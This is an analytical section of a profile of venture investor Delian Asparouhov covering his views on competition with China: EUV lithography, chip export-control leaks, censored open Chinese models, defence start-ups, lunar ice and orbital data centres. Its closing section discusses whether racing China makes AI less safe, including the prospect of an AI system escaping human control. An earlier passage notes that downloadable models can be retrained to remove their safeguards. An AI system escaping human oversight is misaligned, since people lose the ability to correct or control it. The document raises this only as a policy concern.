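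## AI, defence and competition with China

Asparouhov has said far more about China than about AI safety, and his views on AI make most sense as part of his argument about industry. He thinks China is a capable rival that usually carries out its plans, and that power depends on who can make chips, refine metals and reach orbit. In his view, America has let much of that capacity go abroad, so it needs to rebuild fast, with some government help.

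He made most of this case in April 2025 on TBPN (2025). He said President Trump's new tariffs were almost a military exercise, because they had set off the trade war that would come with a real war over Taiwan. China had responded by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets.

AI matters to this argument because it needs advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and because AI models can spread a country's influence abroad. The parts about lithium, medicines and the Moon do not depend on AI. Asparouhov also leaves out the most common reason for an AI race, that the first country to build AI more capable than people might dominate the rest.

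### Making light for chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips. These machines mark out circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Light with a shorter wavelength can produce finer lines. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in the previous generation.

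To make EUV light, the machine drops about 50,000 beads of molten tin a second through a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each bead, and a stronger one heats it into a plasma that emits EUV light. Because glass absorbs EUV, the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses to gather the light, bounce it off a patterned mask and shrink the image onto the wafer.

A particle accelerator can make the same light without tin. Electrons travelling close to the speed of light give off radiation when magnets bend their path. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to pack the electrons into bunches shorter than the wavelength, so that their light waves reinforce one another. According to Tom's Hardware's *China Aims to Use Particle Accelerators to Build Chips*, the design would produce over 1 kilowatt, compared with several hundred watts in the ASML machines that factories use. One accelerator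 would feed several lithography machines. It would replace only the light source, so China would still need the mirrors, masks and precise moving stages.

Asparouhov had read that China claimed to have begun demonstrating such a source. If that was true, he said, cutting China off from ASML might not matter. He saw no way to make ASML move its production to America ("we just don't have leverage") and thought copying its machines was hopeless. He wanted the United States to try an accelerator of its own, perhaps by converting the one at Stanford. He also wanted it to spend about a tenth as much on lithography as on chip factories. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing, so a tenth would be nearly $4 billion.

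He was too gloomy about leverage. ASML already builds its EUV light sources in San Diego, and American pressure had kept its EUV machines out of China since 2019. The Chinese claim also looks weaker now. A month after the interview, Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, judged synchrotrons, the ring-shaped accelerators, useful for research but impractical for manufacturing. In summer 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that China was making about five deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type, that year and that its EUV prototype had not produced any chips. The alarm was premature, but an American accelerator could still be a sensible long-term bet.

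Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) describes Substrate, an American start-up that uses a particle accelerator for lithography. Asparouhov's firm, Founders Fund, was an early investor, and Substrate has held talks with the Commerce and Energy departments, according to The Edge Singapore. TechSpot reports that a 2024 funding round valued the company at over $1 billion. If that date is right, Founders Fund may already have owned part of Substrate when Asparouhov recommended public money for this technology on TBPN. He did not mention the company there, and said there had been little American work on lithography.

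It is too early to know whether Substrate's machine will work. An analyst disputes both the technology and the founders' record in a report covered by Tom's Hardware in *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized*. TechInsights notes that IBM demonstrated something very similar in the early 1990s, but quotes an industry expert who thinks Substrate "definitely" has something. In December 2025 the Commerce Department backed the general idea by announcing a preliminary agreement to put up to $150 million into xLight, another American start-up with an accelerator-based source.

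### How much government he wants

Asparouhov, a founder who spent months waiting for the FAA, wants both faster permits and government spending.

On TBPN, Asparouhov described two ways the government could support an industry. In the first, it promises to buy a product at a fixed price from any American supplier, however the supplier makes it. He suggested this for lithium and cited the NASA programme that pays companies to carry cargo to the Moon in landers of their own design. A guaranteed buyer makes it easier for a company to raise money, and taxpayers pay only for what is delivered. In the second, the government backs one technology that has no market yet, as it did with nuclear weapons. Asparouhov preferred the first for most industries but thought lithography needed the second. He accepted that backing lithography this way might turn out like Solyndra, a solar company that failed after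 receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee.

He also recognises that some rules have a purpose. Founders Fund had looked at magnets, and he said the final refining happens in China partly because the process is so poisonous. He said America could easily copy the process, but a cleaner version might cost ten times as much.

A year later, in a podcast discussion that StationLM's *Venture Roundtable* (2026) transcribes, he put more weight on the limits of state help. He said companies that bring industry back to America must "stand on their own two feet" and cannot depend on the government indefinitely. He feared that some publicly funded projects were copying what China did 20 years ago, but would not name them. The host, Jason Calacanis, proposed government loans that would give the public a share of any profits. Asparouhov has not called for state lending himself. He wants the government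 to pay for early research and act as a first customer, then step back. That policy would also benefit him as an investor in young industrial companies.

### Leaky borders and open models

Asparouhov complained on TBPN that export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad, were being evaded. He said Nvidia was exporting about $20 billion of chips a year to Singapore, where buyers were immediately reselling them to China. He had misread the figure. Nvidia booked revenue on that scale in Singapore, but Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that most of the shipments went elsewhere and that those to Singapore were "insignificant". Many Western companies buy through offices in Singapore.

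C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026, through university purchases and South-East Asian middlemen among other routes. Singapore also opened a fraud investigation into servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Asparouhov was right that the controls leak, but he greatly exaggerated how much of the Singapore trade evaded them.

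Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. Data-centre experts told Asia Times that these companies can easily use Nvidia's best chips in South-East Asia. Stopping smugglers does not prevent this. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

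Chinese AI models are close behind American ones for now. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public American models by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Asparouhov also worries about which subjects those models avoid. Before the Hill and Valley Forum in April 2025, he said he did not want someone in Bulgaria to depend on an AI that refuses to talk about Tiananmen Square. He feared that DeepSeek's free model would become the default for people who cannot afford ChatGPT. He proposed giving American companies faster permits, more data centres and cheaper energy.

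ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* explains that Chinese models are censored under a 2023 law requiring generative AI to "uphold core socialist values", and that foreigners adopt them anyway. Asparouhov's solution of cheap power may lower the price of ChatGPT, but it only partly fits the problem, because people choose Chinese models partly for the ability to download and alter them. Raschka estimated that the best American model of that kind, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leaders, twice as far behind as Kimi. Users can also remove the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored. People can remove a model's safeguards in much the same way, which is why many who worry about AI risk are uneasy about releasing powerful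 models for download, whichever country they come from.

### Defence start-ups and Golden Dome

Asparouhov believes in defence technology but doubts most of the companies selling it. In March 2025 he reportedly predicted that 50–60% of defence start-ups would fail or sell for very little within one to two years. He cited investors putting over $100 million into companies that had no contracts and whose satellites kept failing. TBPN Digest's *Delian Asparouhov on the DOD budget freeze, slop in defense investing* (2025) is the only source for the forecast.

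The forecast runs until March 2027, and there was little sign of a collapse after the first year. In the April 2026 podcast another investor, Larsen Jensen, still thought too much money was going into defence companies, and the shipbuilder Saronic had just raised a very large round. A shake-out would probably help Founders Fund, whose largest investment is in Anduril.

Varda has its own interest in military spending. In late 2025 it and roughly 1,000 other companies won places on the Missile Defense Agency's contract list for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which lets them compete for orders but does not promise them any. The plan includes satellites that would destroy missiles soon after launch. TBPN Digest's *Varda's third capsule returns safely* (2025) reports Asparouhov as saying that the United States now has companies that can build and test such hardware quickly, but that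 Congress might decide the shield costs too much, as happened with President Reagan's version in the 1980s.

By December, according to TBPN Digest, he was arguing that the military should have working equipment before the next election, because a future government would find it harder to cancel. The plan is politically shrewd, but it would commit the country to the system before anyone knew how well it worked.

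### Moon ice and orbital data centres

Asparouhov often compares space exploration to the voyages of the 1400s. On TBPN he said that China's emperor sent out huge ships that came back with elephants and gems, then lost interest, while the Portuguese built trading posts that paid for the next stretch of coast. This simplifies the history, since the Chinese fleets also traded, but the comparison explains what he invests in. He thinks China's Moon programme may fade because no business pays for it, but he prefers to plan as if it will last, since one should "never underestimate" an enemy.

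He sees lunar ice as the prize. Only a few craters are known to hold it, so the first country to start mining could in practice control the supply. Water can be made into rocket fuel, and sending it to low Earth orbit takes much less energy from the Moon than from Earth. In April 2025 he thought the problem of making fuel on the Moon could be solved by the end of the decade. TBPN Digest's *Founders Fund's Delian Asparouhov* (2026) reports that he later gave better-than-even odds that his firm would lead a funding round of at least $10 million in lunar ice mining within five years. According to SpaceNews' *The opportunity beyond orbital data centers*, he told an audience in Washington at the end of April 2026 that the firm had still not made a "real lunar investment".

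He has changed his mind about putting data centres in orbit. Satellites get almost constant sunlight, but every part has to be launched by rocket, and the chips need large radiators because there is no air to carry heat away. In December 2025 he reportedly still expected data centres on the ground to be cheaper in 2030. The following April he told the Washington audience that the case for orbit had become more compelling, because launch costs were falling and opposition to data centres was growing on both left and right. A few weeks earlier he had predicted that at least 15 states would halt data centre construction within about 18 months.

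Many other companies also plan to put data centres in orbit. Via Satellite (2026) lists SpaceX's application for up to a million satellites, a Google project and a planned constellation of 88,000 from the start-up Starcloud. China is building a constellation too, which the National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) treats as a military challenge. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* warns that AI developers could exploit unclear law in space to escape regulation, but calls it very unlikely at first glance that even a tenth of new capacity will go to orbit in the next few years. Foundation for American Innovation's *A Wardenclyffe in Space* cites projections that orbital data centres will cost about three times as much as those on Earth unless launch prices fall tenfold. Asparouhov's earlier scepticism therefore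 still looks right for this decade. Founders Fund should do well either way, since it owns shares in SpaceX and in Crusoe, which builds data centres on the ground.

### Does racing China make AI less safe?

People who fear losing control of AI object to this hurry because a company in a race has less time to test its models and more reason to ignore a worrying result. With a lead of three months, American laboratories could not take the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter asked for without risking their lead. These critics also argue that if an AI system escaped human control, it would matter little which country had built it.

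The usual reply is the techno-optimists' argument from 2023 that an authoritarian China would keep building during an American pause and take the lead. This argument is weaker if Chinese laboratories rely heavily on copying American ones, because slowing the American laboratories would then slow the Chinese ones too.

Asparouhov has addressed only the danger of falling behind, mostly in terms of chips, energy and space. He does not seem to have publicly answered the objection about safety. He came closest in the April 2026 podcast, when he said Founders Fund's libertarian outlook was to accelerate technology and "deal with the societal implications later". The question was about public hostility to AI, and he added that far more people need to share in the gains, so he was probably thinking of jobs and inequality. A government can correct those problems late, though not without harm, but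 it may not be able to correct a loss of control over AI.

Export controls are one policy that both sides can support. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" that chip controls could give American companies a large enough lead that they could use some of it to understand their models. Asparouhov also wants to close the leaks in the controls, but he has not said whether he would want America to use its lead that way.
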